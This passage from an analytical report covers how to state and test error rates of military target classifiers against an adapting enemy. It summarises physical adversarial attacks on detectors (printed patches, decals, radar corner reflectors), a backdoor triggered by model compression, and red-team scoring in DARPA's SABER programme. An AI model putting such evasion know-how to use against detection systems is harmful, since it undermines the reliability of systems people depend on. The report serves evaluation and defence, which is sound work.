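The experiments also give reason to doubt that one setting can describe an enemy for long. Benfield and colleagues varied the number of training items that the simulated enemy could alter. The classifier trained against an enemy that could alter ten items did best on text from 2001 and 2006, but on text from 2002 and 2003 it did worse than classifiers trained against an enemy that could alter fewer. Someone fielding a classifier in 2001 could not have known which setting would work best in each later year.

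### How far a wrong cost matters

In the worked example, all these costs affect the results by changing the reach. The table gives the lowest average error for each reach, calculated with the formula for the leader–follower game. The last two columns show the results for a fielder who assumes a reach of 1 and commits to a threshold of 0.5.

| True reach | Lowest average error | Miss rate at threshold 0.5 | Average error at threshold 0.5 |
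|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 0.5 | 22.7% | 15.9% | 23.4% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 40.1% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 69.1% | 50.0% |

The threshold is a reasonable choice throughout. Even if the enemy disguises nothing, the average error is only about three percentage points above the best possible, and at a reach of 1.5 it is 0.3 points above. The promised error rate is much less reliable. If the reach is really 1.5, a fielder who promised an error rate of 30.9 percent gets 40.4 percent and misses half the targets.

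A rough estimate of the enemy's costs may therefore be good enough to design a classifier but not to certify one. If an analyst knows only that the reach is between 0.75 and 1.25, the lowest average error could be anywhere from 26.6 to 35.4 percent.

### RAND's patches and reflectors

The 2022 RAND report includes some of the most direct evidence on the burdens of physical disguise. Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep through scrub and high desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). On some runs the Jeep carried printed patches with colourful patterns that a program had designed to confuse a detector. The team used three detectors, each trained on a different collection of overhead images, and gave the simulated enemy complete knowledge of all three.

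Patches added to images digitally cut detection rates to nearly zero. Printed patches worked only up to about 100 feet (30 metres), above which the camera could no longer resolve the patterns. Even at 100 feet, the patches had only limited success in the published examples, where the detectors marked the Jeep as two objects instead of one. That would count as an error on a benchmark, but an analyst would still look in the right place.

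Zhang and colleagues conclude that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic distances, so only a nearly stationary target could use one. With the same camera and lens, a patch must grow in proportion to the distance to cover the same number of pixels. But a longer lens enlarges both the patch and the vehicle in the image, so the number of pixels across the vehicle may be a better guide than the camera's height to whether a patch will work. The researchers advise the fielder to use a detector that can recognise targets at the smallest possible scale.

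They also calculate that a patch with a 99 percent success rate would still let the detector identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, because the patch would fail in one of every hundred frames and the camera records 30 frames a second. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But successive frames show the same patch from almost the same angle, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

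For radar, Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors one foot wide, which are cheap and portable. They measured mean average precision, which rates from 0 to 100 percent how well a model finds vehicles and identifies their types. The score was 57 percent without reflectors and 32 percent with one at the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the researchers retrained the model on vehicles with a reflector at the centre, the score recovered to 56 percent.

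That recovery came from the fielder responding to one known disguise. The enemy had no chance to respond in turn, perhaps by moving the reflectors, so 56 percent is not an equilibrium figure. In later simulations by Lemeire and colleagues, well-chosen positions did far more damage than random ones, which suggests that the enemy could have responded further. Zhang and colleagues argue separately against reflectors, because bright spots draw attention and might prompt the fielder to send a camera.

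They found that hiding from detectors was less of a danger than academic research implies, partly because cruder methods often work better. In one of their tests, a program that identifies speakers by voice was right 82 percent of the time on untouched recordings. A sophisticated attack lowered this to 70 percent, adding static lowered it to 56 percent, and reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32 percent.

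This result supports the claim that sophisticated attacks are impractical, but it offers little reassurance to whoever fields the classifier. The enemy's ability to evade the classifier depends on the cheapest disguise that works, however it was devised. If a tarpaulin hides a tank as well as a computed pattern does, the pattern's high cost has no effect on the miss rate.

### Printed disguises since 2022

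Later trials conflict on whether printed patterns work from the air. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked a detector trained partly on one of the image collections that RAND used. They put a patch about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car roof and photographed it from heights of about 40 and 60 metres, both above the height at which RAND's patches stopped working. The reported ratio for the "objectness" score, the detector's confidence that it sees an object, ranged from 0.197 to 0.343. This is probably the score with the patch divided by the score without it, in which case the patch removed about two-thirds to four-fifths of the detector's confidence.

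This is evidence against a fixed limit of 100 feet, although a lower score causes a miss only if it falls below the threshold set by the detector's operator. The simulated enemy also had full knowledge of the detector. Digital tests would have led that enemy to choose the wrong disguise for outdoor use, because strips placed around the car did best in those tests, with an average reduction of 85.5 percent, but the roof patch did best outdoors.

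*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) found no detectable effect from printed decals. The researchers had designed the decals around physical limits, including the colours their printer could produce, the flat area available on a vehicle and the detail that a camera loses with height. A decal two metres wide had 256 dots across, but each camera pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so the camera recorded only about 36 pixels across the decal. Such blurring would explain why RAND's patches failed as the drone climbed.

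The physical test puts an upper bound of 13.3 percent on the decals' success rate, the same bound that 21 independent trials with no successes would give at 95 percent confidence. The success rate in simulation was 12.1 percent, which is below that bound, so the test cannot show that the decals work less well outdoors than in simulation.

Shrestha and colleagues also compared each decal with a control of the same size. Much of the raw effect on detectors came from having any object of that size on the roof, and the computed pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points of error for any detector. A plain sheet may therefore give the enemy most of the benefit without any knowledge of the classifier. Restricting the pattern to printable colours did not reliably weaken it. Against three of six networks that label images pixel by pixel, the printable pattern worked better than one using evenly spaced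 digital colours.

Other recent work is further from battlefield conditions. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* ran its physical test by projecting patterns onto 18-centimetre model vehicles in near-darkness, and took too few pictures to calculate the usual precision score. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) avoids the problem of a small patch by covering the whole vehicle with a pattern. It varies the viewing angle, but its simulated distances are only 5 to 15 metres, far closer than most reconnaissance drones would fly.

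The trials suggest that reach varies with distance, angle and camera. In the worked example, suppose the enemy has a reach of 1 in half of the encounters and none in the rest. At a threshold of 0.5, the miss rate is then 18.8 percent, the average of 30.9 percent with that reach and 6.7 percent without it. A fielder could report that figure only if it knew how often each kind of encounter would occur, which the enemy can also influence.

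### An enemy that wants false alarms

So far this report has assumed that the enemy wants to hide. RAND's study made the same assumption and left deception, the use of decoys to cause false alarms, for later work. Zhang and colleagues describe why an enemy might prefer deception. False alarms occupy the people who check the detections, and enough false alarms could force the fielder to ignore the system.

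Suppose that, in the worked example, the fielder commits to a threshold of 0.5 and promises an average error of 30.9 percent. The enemy leaves its targets alone and raises the scores of non-targets by up to 1. Every non-target that would have scored at least −0.5 now triggers an alarm:

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(−0.5) = 69.1%

miss rate = Φ(0.5 − 2) = 6.7%

The average is 37.9 percent, seven points above the promised figure. The fielder was right about how large the enemy's changes could be but wrong about their direction. The fielder had lowered the threshold to catch hidden targets, which made false alarms easier to cause.

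| Threshold | Average error if the enemy hides targets | Average error if the enemy causes false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 37.9% |
| 1 | 32.9% | 32.9% |
| 1.5 | 37.9% | 30.9% |

If the people fielding the classifier don't know whether the enemy will try to hide or to cause false alarms, they can keep the threshold at 1. This raises the average error by two points if the enemy hides and lowers it by five if the enemy causes false alarms. But an enemy that does both can raise the average error to 50 percent at any threshold.

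The calculation assumes the enemy can alter every non-target, which is unlikely when most of them are civilian lorries. A real enemy would probably add decoys of its own, and the number of false alarms would then depend on how many it could build. Zhang and colleagues point out that decoys can also help the fielder, because each one it identifies becomes a training example, whereas a successfully hidden target leaves no record.

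An enemy that can reach the fielder's computers has more possible aims. Those listed in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) include slowing a system down, flooding it with false positives and making its output too unreliable to trust. Delaying the classifier's answer by ten seconds might save the enemy's tanks without changing either error rate.

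Even an enemy that only wants to hide may not value all of its vehicles equally. Suppose command vehicles make up 5 percent of targets, and the enemy spends enough on them to achieve a reach of 2 while leaving everything else undisguised. At a threshold of 0.5, the overall miss rate is only 9.8 percent, far below the promised 30.9 percent, but the classifier misses 69 percent of the command vehicles. If the classifier was bought to find those vehicles, the overall rate makes it look more successful than it is.

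### An enemy that chooses imperfectly

The models also assume that the enemy picks its best option every time. A common way to relax this assumption is quantal response, in which better options are more likely but not certain. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, use a version in which the follower chooses an action a with probability

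P(a) = exp(λV(a)) / Σ exp(λV(b))

V(a) is the value of action a to the follower, equal to the negative of its cost, and the sum covers every available action b. λ measures how rational the follower is. At λ = 0 the follower chooses at random, and as λ grows its behaviour approaches the best response.

The invented radar and heat classifiers show the effect. Suppose that the enemy sees which one the fielder has bought, and that each percentage point of miss rate is worth 1 to it. It chooses among no disguise, nets and blankets:

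| Rationality λ | Miss rate, radar classifier | Miss rate, heat classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| 0.05 | 41.8% | 31.2% |
| 0.1 | 48.8% | 36.6% |
| Best response | 50.0% | 40.0% |

The heat classifier is the better purchase unless the enemy chooses almost at random, but its expected miss rate could be from 23 to 40 percent, depending on λ.

The enemy's mistakes always help the fielder in this table because the game is zero-sum, but they can hurt the fielder in other games. The hurried enemy in the convoy example counts using nets as a loss of 45 points, so its best response to the radar classifier is blankets, and the miss rate is 10 percent. With λ at 0.05, the same enemy would use nets about 30 percent of the time. Each use is a mistake for the enemy, but nets hide half of its vehicles, so the expected miss rate rises to 20.7 percent. This is more than double the rate a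 fielder would have promised by assuming the enemy always chooses its best response.

The US Coast Guard's PROTECT system, which began scheduling patrols in the port of Boston in 2011, used quantal response to model attackers. But attacks on ports are so rare that running such a system produces almost no data on attackers' choices against which to test the model. Experiments with volunteers can supply many more choices, but a volunteer playing for small sums is a doubtful substitute for an army with staff officers, doctrine and weeks to plan.

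An army might make fewer careless choices than an individual, which would mean a high λ. Its mistakes might also be systematic rather than random, as when a headquarters orders nets on every vehicle because the manual requires them. No value of λ would describe such a headquarters well.

### Working out the enemy's aims from its choices

If the enemy's values affect its choices, the fielder can try to infer those values from the choices. Chen and colleagues study a repeated game in which the leader knows the form of the follower's cost function but not its parameters. After each round, the leader finds the parameter values that make the follower's past choices most likely. It then chooses its next action partly to learn more from the follower's response. To predict how much it will learn, it uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data would distinguish one parameter value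 from another. They prove that the estimates converge on the true values, and in their simulations this active approach reached the equilibrium faster than passive observation.

A small calculation shows why the leader has to vary its own moves. Suppose the fielder of the radar classifier sees one vehicle under nets for every two under blankets. Let d be the enemy's dislike of delay, in points of miss rate. Nets are then worth 50 − d to the enemy and blankets 10, so the formula for quantal response gives

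ln(1/2) = λ(40 − d)

One equation cannot determine both λ and d. The enemy might be fairly careful and dislike delay slightly more than it values the extra concealment (λ = 0.1, d = 47), or it might be careless and strongly dislike delay (λ = 0.01, d = 109).

Now suppose the fielder switches to the heat classifier and sees one vehicle under nets for every forty under blankets. Nets are worth 20 − d and blankets 40, which gives a second equation:

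ln(1/40) = λ(−20 − d)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives ln 20 = 60λ, so λ is 0.05 and d is about 54. To learn this, the fielder had to put both classifiers into service and wait for the enemy to respond to each. It also needed accurate counts of disguised vehicles, even though the disguises were meant to hide them.

Chen and colleagues' second method balances exploration, which yields information, against exploitation, which keeps the leader's immediate losses low. An online seller who explores by testing prices loses some revenue. A military that fielded its weaker classifier to see how the enemy reacted would miss more targets while it learned.

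A correct belief about the enemy may not give the lowest cost. *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) analyses a leader that plans several moves ahead, then updates its belief about the follower and plans again. In one numerical example, the leader's total cost was 1,493.9 when it held the true belief throughout and 1,390.6 when it held a false one.

The change of plan explains this. The leader with the true belief chose the best plan for all five steps, accepting high early costs for the sake of later gains, but after three steps it replanned and abandoned the rest. The leader with the false belief happened to choose opening moves with a lower cost, 1,227.7 compared with 1,443.2. Its later moves had a higher cost, 162.9 compared with 50.7, but its total cost was still lower.

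Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of two moving agents avoiding a collision. On average the true belief still came closest to the lowest cost, and false beliefs were usually much worse, so this is not a general argument for ignorance. The result also depends on replanning, because a leader that commits once to a plan it will carry out in full cannot do better than to optimise against the follower's true response. The fielder of a sealed missile is in that position, but the fielder of software with regular updates may not be. If the enemy prepares for an announced series of updates and the fielder then changes the series, a correct model of the enemy no longer guarantees the best result. Nobody seems to have tested how large this effect would be for a classifier.

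### What peacetime can reveal

Zhang and colleagues recommend that a threat assessment ask whether the enemy wants to interfere with a particular system, what it could plausibly do and what that would cost it. Different observations help answer each question. An enemy short of nets shows its priorities by which vehicles it covers first. Spending on inflatable tanks suggests that it wants to cause false alarms, and spending on heat blankets suggests that it wants to hide. Crews that remove their nets before every move show that they value speed more than concealment on the road.

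Most such observations give a limit on the enemy's preferences instead of an exact value. If an enemy that knows it faces the radar classifier uses blankets and leaves its nets in storage, it probably values avoiding delay at more than 40 points of miss rate. The fielder may not need a more exact figure, because any value above 40 leads to the same choice and the same miss rate of 10 percent, provided the enemy chooses well.

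An upper limit on the enemy's reach is harder to establish than a lower one. Suppose analysts compare captured vehicles with and without their disguises and find that the scores differ by as much as 0.8. The enemy's reach is then at least 0.8, and the lowest average error is at least 27.4 percent. The fielder needs the upper limit to guarantee an error rate, but captured vehicles are a poor guide to it because the best-disguised ones are the least likely to be found.

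The fielder can estimate some of the enemy's costs in peacetime. It can buy or copy a net, time a crew putting it up, and measure how much it slows the vehicle. Together with the measured change in the classifier's score, these trials would give a fair estimate of c, the cost per unit of change.

The reach is B divided by c, and we can learn much less about B in peacetime. Nobody is firing at the enemy's vehicles, so it loses nothing when a tank is detected, and its crews may put up camouflage nets only for inspections. If the classifier is still secret or unfinished, the enemy has not yet responded to it. An enemy that expects surveillance can also hold back its best disguises, or stage an exercise to suggest that it cares more about speed than it does.

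The enemy's conduct in another war would be better evidence, particularly if its opponent there used a similar classifier. The side fielding the classifier would still have to allow for differences in the stakes, because an army that left its lorries uncovered in a distant expedition might cover every one when defending its capital.

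## Whether an equilibrium error rate can be tested and stays valid

A military that cannot learn in peacetime how an enemy will respond can ask its own testers to attack the classifier. In a leader–follower game, they try to find the error rate that the enemy's best response would cause. Apart from sampling error, trials can understate this rate but not overstate it, because the testers may miss the best attack. A mathematical proof can give an upper bound on the rate, which holds as long as the enemy stays within the limits that the proof assumes.

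### Lower bounds from attacks and upper bounds from proofs

Take a fixed classifier and an enemy that wants only to hide its targets. Let m(a) be the miss rate under attack a, and let M be the miss rate under the most damaging attack open to the enemy. For every attack that the testers try,

m(a) ≤ M ≤ U

where U is a limit that somebody has proved for all permitted attacks. Trying more attacks can raise the lower bound, and a better proof can reduce the upper one.

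Suppose the score in the worked example is calculated in two stages from two features, A and B. The first stage doubles A and leaves B unchanged. The second adds the doubled A to three times B, so the score is 2A + 3B. The enemy can alter either feature, but not both, by up to a third of a unit. It does best by lowering B by the full third, which lowers the score by 1.

A simple proof treats each stage separately. The first stage enlarges a change at most twofold and the second at most threefold, so no attack can move the score by more than 2 × 3 × ⅓ = 2. This is true but loose, because neither feature gets both enlargements. With the threshold at 0.5, and testers whose best attack lowers scores by only 0.6, the figures are:

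| Source of the figure | Largest drop in score | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack the testers found | 0.6 | 18.4% |
| Enemy's best response | 1 | 30.9% |
| Limit from the proof | 2 | 69.1% |

This two-feature classifier is easy to solve exactly. An image network has many stages and often millions of parameters, so the exact middle figure usually can't be computed, and looseness at each stage can multiply.

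The gap matters when a military decides whether to accept a classifier. Attack trials can justify rejecting one, but they cannot by themselves justify accepting it against every permitted attack. If the contract allows a miss rate of 25 percent, this classifier should fail, but it will pass unless the testers find an attack that lowers scores by more than about 0.8. If the contract allows 40 percent, the classifier should pass, but only a tighter proof could establish that, because however many attacks the testers try, a better one might exist.

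Like any worst-case guarantee, the upper bound holds only within its assumed limits. A new net that altered B by a full unit would raise the miss rate to 93.3 percent.

The lower bound depends on what the enemy wants. If the enemy cares about more than hiding, a damaging attack in a trial shows what could happen, but the enemy may not choose that attack. In the convoy example, the enemy is in a hurry and avoids using nets, so trials with nets would overstate the equilibrium miss rate.

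### Twenty attacks with 59 trials each

An acceptance plan might list 20 attacks and require the classifier to complete 59 trials against each one without a miss. By the zero-failure formula, a classifier that misses 5 percent of targets under a given attack has a 4.85 percent chance of passing those 59 trials.

Running 59 trials per attack is enough, even with 20 attacks, because the classifier must pass all 20 tests. If it is weak against even one attack, its chance of passing the whole plan cannot exceed its chance of passing that one test. Statisticians who run 20 tests at once often make each one stricter, because the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of tests. That would be necessary here if the classifier could qualify by passing any one of the 20, since a classifier that missed 5 percent of targets under every attack would then qualify about 63 percent of the time.

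The cost falls on good classifiers. The plan takes 1,180 trials, and a single miss anywhere means rejection. If the true miss rate is 0.1 percent against every attack, the chance of passing is

0.999^1180 = 31%

To pass nine times in ten, a classifier would need a true miss rate below about 0.009 percent, or one in 11,000. Allowing a miss or two per attack helps far more than it costs. All three plans below give the same protection against a classifier that misses 5 percent of targets under any listed attack:

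| Misses allowed per attack | Trials per attack | Total trials | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,180 | 31% | below 0.001% |
| 1 | 93 | 1,860 | 92% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 124 | 2,480 | 99% | 6% |

The last two columns assume that misses are independent. All three plans would almost certainly reject a classifier with a miss rate of 1 percent, so a fielder who would be content with that rate should avoid them.

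Testers may also want to report the worst miss rate they measured as a lower bound, but with 20 attacks that rate is likely to be too high. If the true miss rate is 5 percent under every attack and each attack is tried 59 times, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one attack will show six or more misses, a rate above 10 percent. Testers can correct for this by repeating the worst attack on fresh targets and reporting only the second result.

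### Attacks missing from the list

A pass says nothing about a twenty-first attack. The classifier could miss every target under it and still have passed all 1,180 trials.

If a tester draws the 20 attacks at random from a large pool and none defeats the classifier, the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 14 percent of the attacks in the pool would. A pool of 1,000 attacks could still contain more than a hundred that work, and an enemy looks for one of those rather than drawing attacks at random.

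Some attacks also escape a test because engineers change the model afterwards. Smith and Ingram describe research on attacks that take effect when engineers compress a model to fit a small onboard computer. Rounding the model's parameters triggers the attack. Trials on the uncompressed version would miss it, so testers should use the exact software that will go into the weapon.

The list will also become outdated. The National Academies expect attacks on AI to follow the pattern of cyberattacks in the early 2000s, with individual attacks evolving rapidly before more comprehensive defences appear.

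An enemy can even prepare an attack by behaving predictably. *Artificial Intelligence and War*, Kuntz's June 2025 report for the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for tools to measure and mitigate the errors of military AI. In one scenario it warns of, a missile always feints to the right before it strikes, and the defender's algorithm learns the habit from years of observed flights. Just before an invasion, the enemy reprograms the missile to feint left. By analogy, a tester would list the pattern of net the enemy used on exercises, even if the enemy planned to fight with another.

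### Whether play settles

So far the classifier has stayed fixed. If the side fielding it keeps updating it, an error rate can remain valid only if the two sides reach a point where neither wants to change. In the worked example, where both sides move simultaneously and each unit of disguise carries a penalty, no pair of pure strategies meets this condition.

As in the earlier example of retraining, disguised targets sit just below the threshold of 1, so the fielder lowers it to catch them. An enemy with a reach of 1 then moves the targets below the new threshold, and the fielder lowers it again.

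The threshold doesn't keep falling forever if the fielder always picks the best one for the latest images. At 0.5, the disguised targets sit just below the threshold, and every object that scores between 0.5 and 1.5 is a non-target. The fielder can therefore raise the threshold to 1.5 without missing any more targets, which cuts the false-alarm rate from 30.9 to 6.7 percent. This is as good as lowering the threshold to catch the disguised targets, and once the threshold is below 0.5, it is better. After the enemy moves its targets to just under 1.5, the fielder's best threshold is 1, and the threshold starts to fall again.

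| Threshold | Average error before the enemy responds | Average error after it responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 32.9% |
| 0.75 | 16.6% | 31.4% |
| 0.5 | 18.8% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 18.8% | 37.9% |

A military that measured the classifier's error right after each update would always report between 15.9 and 18.8 percent, but the error would be between 30.9 and 37.9 percent once the enemy had adapted to the update.

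The cycle exists because the enemy saves effort by stopping just below the threshold. If changes of up to one unit took no effort, the enemy could lower every target by the full unit. The fielder's best threshold would then be 0.5, neither side would gain by changing its strategy, and the average error would stay at 30.9 percent.

An equilibrium also exists if each side can randomise among a finite number of settings (a mixed strategy), by a theorem that John Nash published in 1950. But two sides that only respond to each other's last move may never reach it. In tests of the spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues, for example, the results alternated between two values.

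Committing to 0.5, as in the leader–follower game, also stops the cycle. But a cheaper or better net would increase the enemy's reach, so even the resulting error rate of 30.9 percent should be reported with a date.

### The speed of repair

Zhang and colleagues compare military AI with the electronic warfare of the Second World War, when the Allied and Axis powers kept inventing radio and radar devices and ways to defeat them. They conclude that speed is important, because each side had to recognise that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and issue a replacement. In a war that involves AI, they expect both sides to fail often and the side that reacts faster to have the advantage.

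They estimate that developing a software patch or a new tactic takes days to weeks, installing an update takes hours, and training people takes weeks. The time to detect an attack is "highly variable" and depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often people make spot checks. They say that once the fielder has found an attack, protecting a model against that specific example is often trivial, as their own retraining against radar reflectors suggested.

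Kuntz describes a similar exchange in Ukraine. Ukrainian operators steered small drones over Russian targets and detonated the drones by radio. The Russians jammed the radio link, and the Ukrainians responded partly by giving the drones an image-recognition algorithm that could identify the target and set off the charge.

If the contest works like this, a single error rate leaves out what the fielder most needs to know. A natural conclusion, though Zhang and colleagues do not draw it themselves, is to state reliability with two times. The time to failure, F, runs from the day a version enters service until the enemy has a working disguise in general use. The time to repair, D, runs from then until the fielder has a working fix in service. If m₀ is the miss rate before the disguise appears and m₁ the miss rate after it,

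average miss rate = (F × m₀ + D × m₁) / (F + D)

In the worked example with a threshold of 1, m₀ is 15.9 percent and m₁ is 50 percent. If the enemy needs 60 days to respond, and the fielder needs 20 days to notice, nine to write a patch and one to install it, the average miss rate is 27.3 percent. If noticing takes 120 days, the average rises to 39.2 percent. Installing the patch in an hour instead of a day would make almost no difference.

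Detection is slow because a missed target raises no alarm. Suppose one return in a hundred is a target, and analysts check 1,000 of the returns the classifier classified as non-targets. They would expect to find about two missed targets before the enemy adapts and about six afterwards. If they raised an alert at five or more, they would detect the change 71 percent of the time and raise a false alert about 4 percent of the time. At 100 checks a day, each test takes ten days. The analysts must also be able to recognize targets whose disguise fooled the classifier.

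Testing the repair also takes time. If the testers can run 20 trials a day, the 1,180-trial plan takes 59 days. Leaving the old version in service that long would raise the average miss rate from 27.3 to 36.3 percent. Repeating only the 59 trials for the disguise that prompted the repair would take three days and keep the average at 28 percent, but the fielder would not know whether the patch had reopened an older weakness. The fielder could limit the harm by withdrawing the classifier and relying on people until the tests were complete.

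Kuntz would shorten the repair by equipping combat units to build a database and train a new algorithm in the field. She thinks this may be the only way to keep up with a fast-changing battlefield. But according to the National Academies, retraining after deployment gives an enemy a chance to corrupt the training data. A unit that collects its own images in a hurry would have little time to check them.

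The main weakness of the averaged figure is that the enemy can choose when the failure occurs. It might store its new nets until the day of a major attack. If the battle lasts a week and the repair takes a month, the miss rate during the battle is 50 percent, whatever the yearly average. It is therefore more useful to report the two times separately, so that a commander can compare the repair time with the likely length of the battle.

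### What military red teams measure

The US defence research agency DARPA has a programme called SABER, which aims to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems in realistic conditions. DARPA says the programme is needed because earlier attacks took place in simulation or in unusually clean physical conditions, and because the operational security risks of such systems "remain largely unknown".

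The plan that Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, presented to prospective contractors has two exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle. In the other, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail its mission. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments. The team combines physical objects, attacks on AI, hacking and electronic warfare, and its score is

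R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, both normalised, and the three weights θ add up to one. R rises when attacks do more damage or take less time or money. The goal is for R to exceed its starting value by 10 percent in the second experiment, 20 percent in the third and 40 percent in the fourth.

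In an invented example with equal weights, an attack cuts a vehicle's speed to 40 percent of normal, with T at 0.5 and C at 0.6. The denominator is 0.5, so R is 2. An attack that cuts the speed only to 80 percent, with T at 0.3 and C at 0.4, also scores 2. Including the cost makes sense because a real enemy would care about it, but a reader can't work out the damage from R alone. Bastian calls 1/R a proxy for operational security risk. By this formula, 1/R falls as attacks become more effective, so a lower value must mean a higher risk.

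P, T and C would be more useful if reported separately. The inputs to the game models include each attack's damage and cost, and SABER's experiments would measure both. The measured costs would be those of an American red team with its own laboratories, so an analyst would have to adjust them for the enemy in question.

Several features of the programme match the leader–follower model. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the experiments will give the red team different levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none, and will vary how stealthy the attacks are. The team will learn from one assessment to the next, which makes it more like a real follower than a fixed list of 20 attacks is. The results could give lower bounds on the damage an enemy could do at each level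 of knowledge.

The experiments could not show the equilibrium, because only one side adapts. DARPA rules out any back-and-forth with the team that operates the vehicle or drone. The red team will share what it learns, but making the systems more robust is outside the programme's scope. The experiments are also short for a large acceptance plan. Each lasts at least seven days, and completing 1,180 trials in seven days would require about 169 a day.

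Kuntz sees no sign of department-wide metrics for the accuracy of military AI, although some programmes have excellent ones. She wants tools to measure whether an algorithm works for a particular use on a particular day (accuracy) and whether it will work in similar but not identical uses later (robustness). She also wants wargames with instruments that record both the effects of one side's weapons and the tactics of the other. Such a wargame would come closer to measuring the outcome of a game, because both sides would make moves.

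None of this work reports an equilibrium error rate. SABER's metrics measure how effective the red team is, and Kuntz proposes kinds of tools but gives no formula for the result. Zhang and colleagues mention that their experiment on the enemy's knowledge could continue as a cat-and-mouse game, in which the enemy learns of the fielder's defences, but they leave that analysis to other researchers.

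A programme could collect the missing evidence by having the two teams take turns. The red team would get a fixed budget and several weeks to attack, and the fielder's team would then get the same time to retrain. Testers would measure the error rates after every turn. If the rates stopped changing, the testers could use them as an estimate of an equilibrium for those two teams. If the rates cycled, the testers could report the range. In the threshold example, the average error after the enemy's turns would range from 30.9 to 37.9 percent.

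### A test report with its assumptions stated

Each error rate depends on an assumed enemy, so a test report could state that assumption beside the rate. The table below does this for the worked example with the threshold at 0.5. The first three rows use invented trial results, and the others use calculations.

| Enemy's knowledge | Enemy's means and costs | Enemy's goal | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Kind of figure |
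|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No disguise | None | 6.7% | 30.9% | Estimate from a sample |
| Public information | Existing nets, which lower scores by 0.4 | Hide | 13.6% | 30.9% | Lower bound |
| Full copy | Best disguise found in six weeks, which lowers scores by 0.6 | Hide | 18.4% | 30.9% | Lower bound |
| Full copy | Reach of 1, estimated from the price of nets | Hide | 30.9% | 30.9% | Prediction from a model |
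| Full copy | Any change of up to a third of a unit to one feature, at no cost | Hide | 69.1% | 30.9% | Upper bound |
| Full copy | Can raise the score of any non-target by 1 | Cause false alarms | 6.7% | 69.1% | Prediction from a model |

A contract that demanded "a miss rate below 20 percent" would be ambiguous, because the classifier meets that limit in the first three rows and the last, but not in the other two. Before the tests begin, the fielder should therefore choose which row decides acceptance. Otherwise the supplier will argue for the row with the lowest miss rate.

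The report would also need to give the number of trials, the software version and every threshold that operators may use. Kuntz proposes that commanders should be able to require more confidence from a targeting algorithm when civilians are nearby. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 would increase the miss rate from 6.7 to 30.9 percent for undisguised targets, and from 30.9 to 69.1 percent against an enemy with a reach of 1. An enemy that knew the rule could cause this increase by parking beside a school, so the report should give the error rates at both thresholds.

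The threat assessment that Zhang and colleagues recommend also covers how the fielder could respond to an attack and what the response would cost. A report could express this as time. A military can measure its time to repair in peacetime by disguising some vehicles in a new way, without warning the unit that operates the classifier, and counting the days until a tested fix is in service. The time to failure depends on the enemy and is harder to measure. The time a red team needs to produce a working attack, which SABER records, is a starting point, but the enemy would also need time to manufacture the disguise and issue it to its units.
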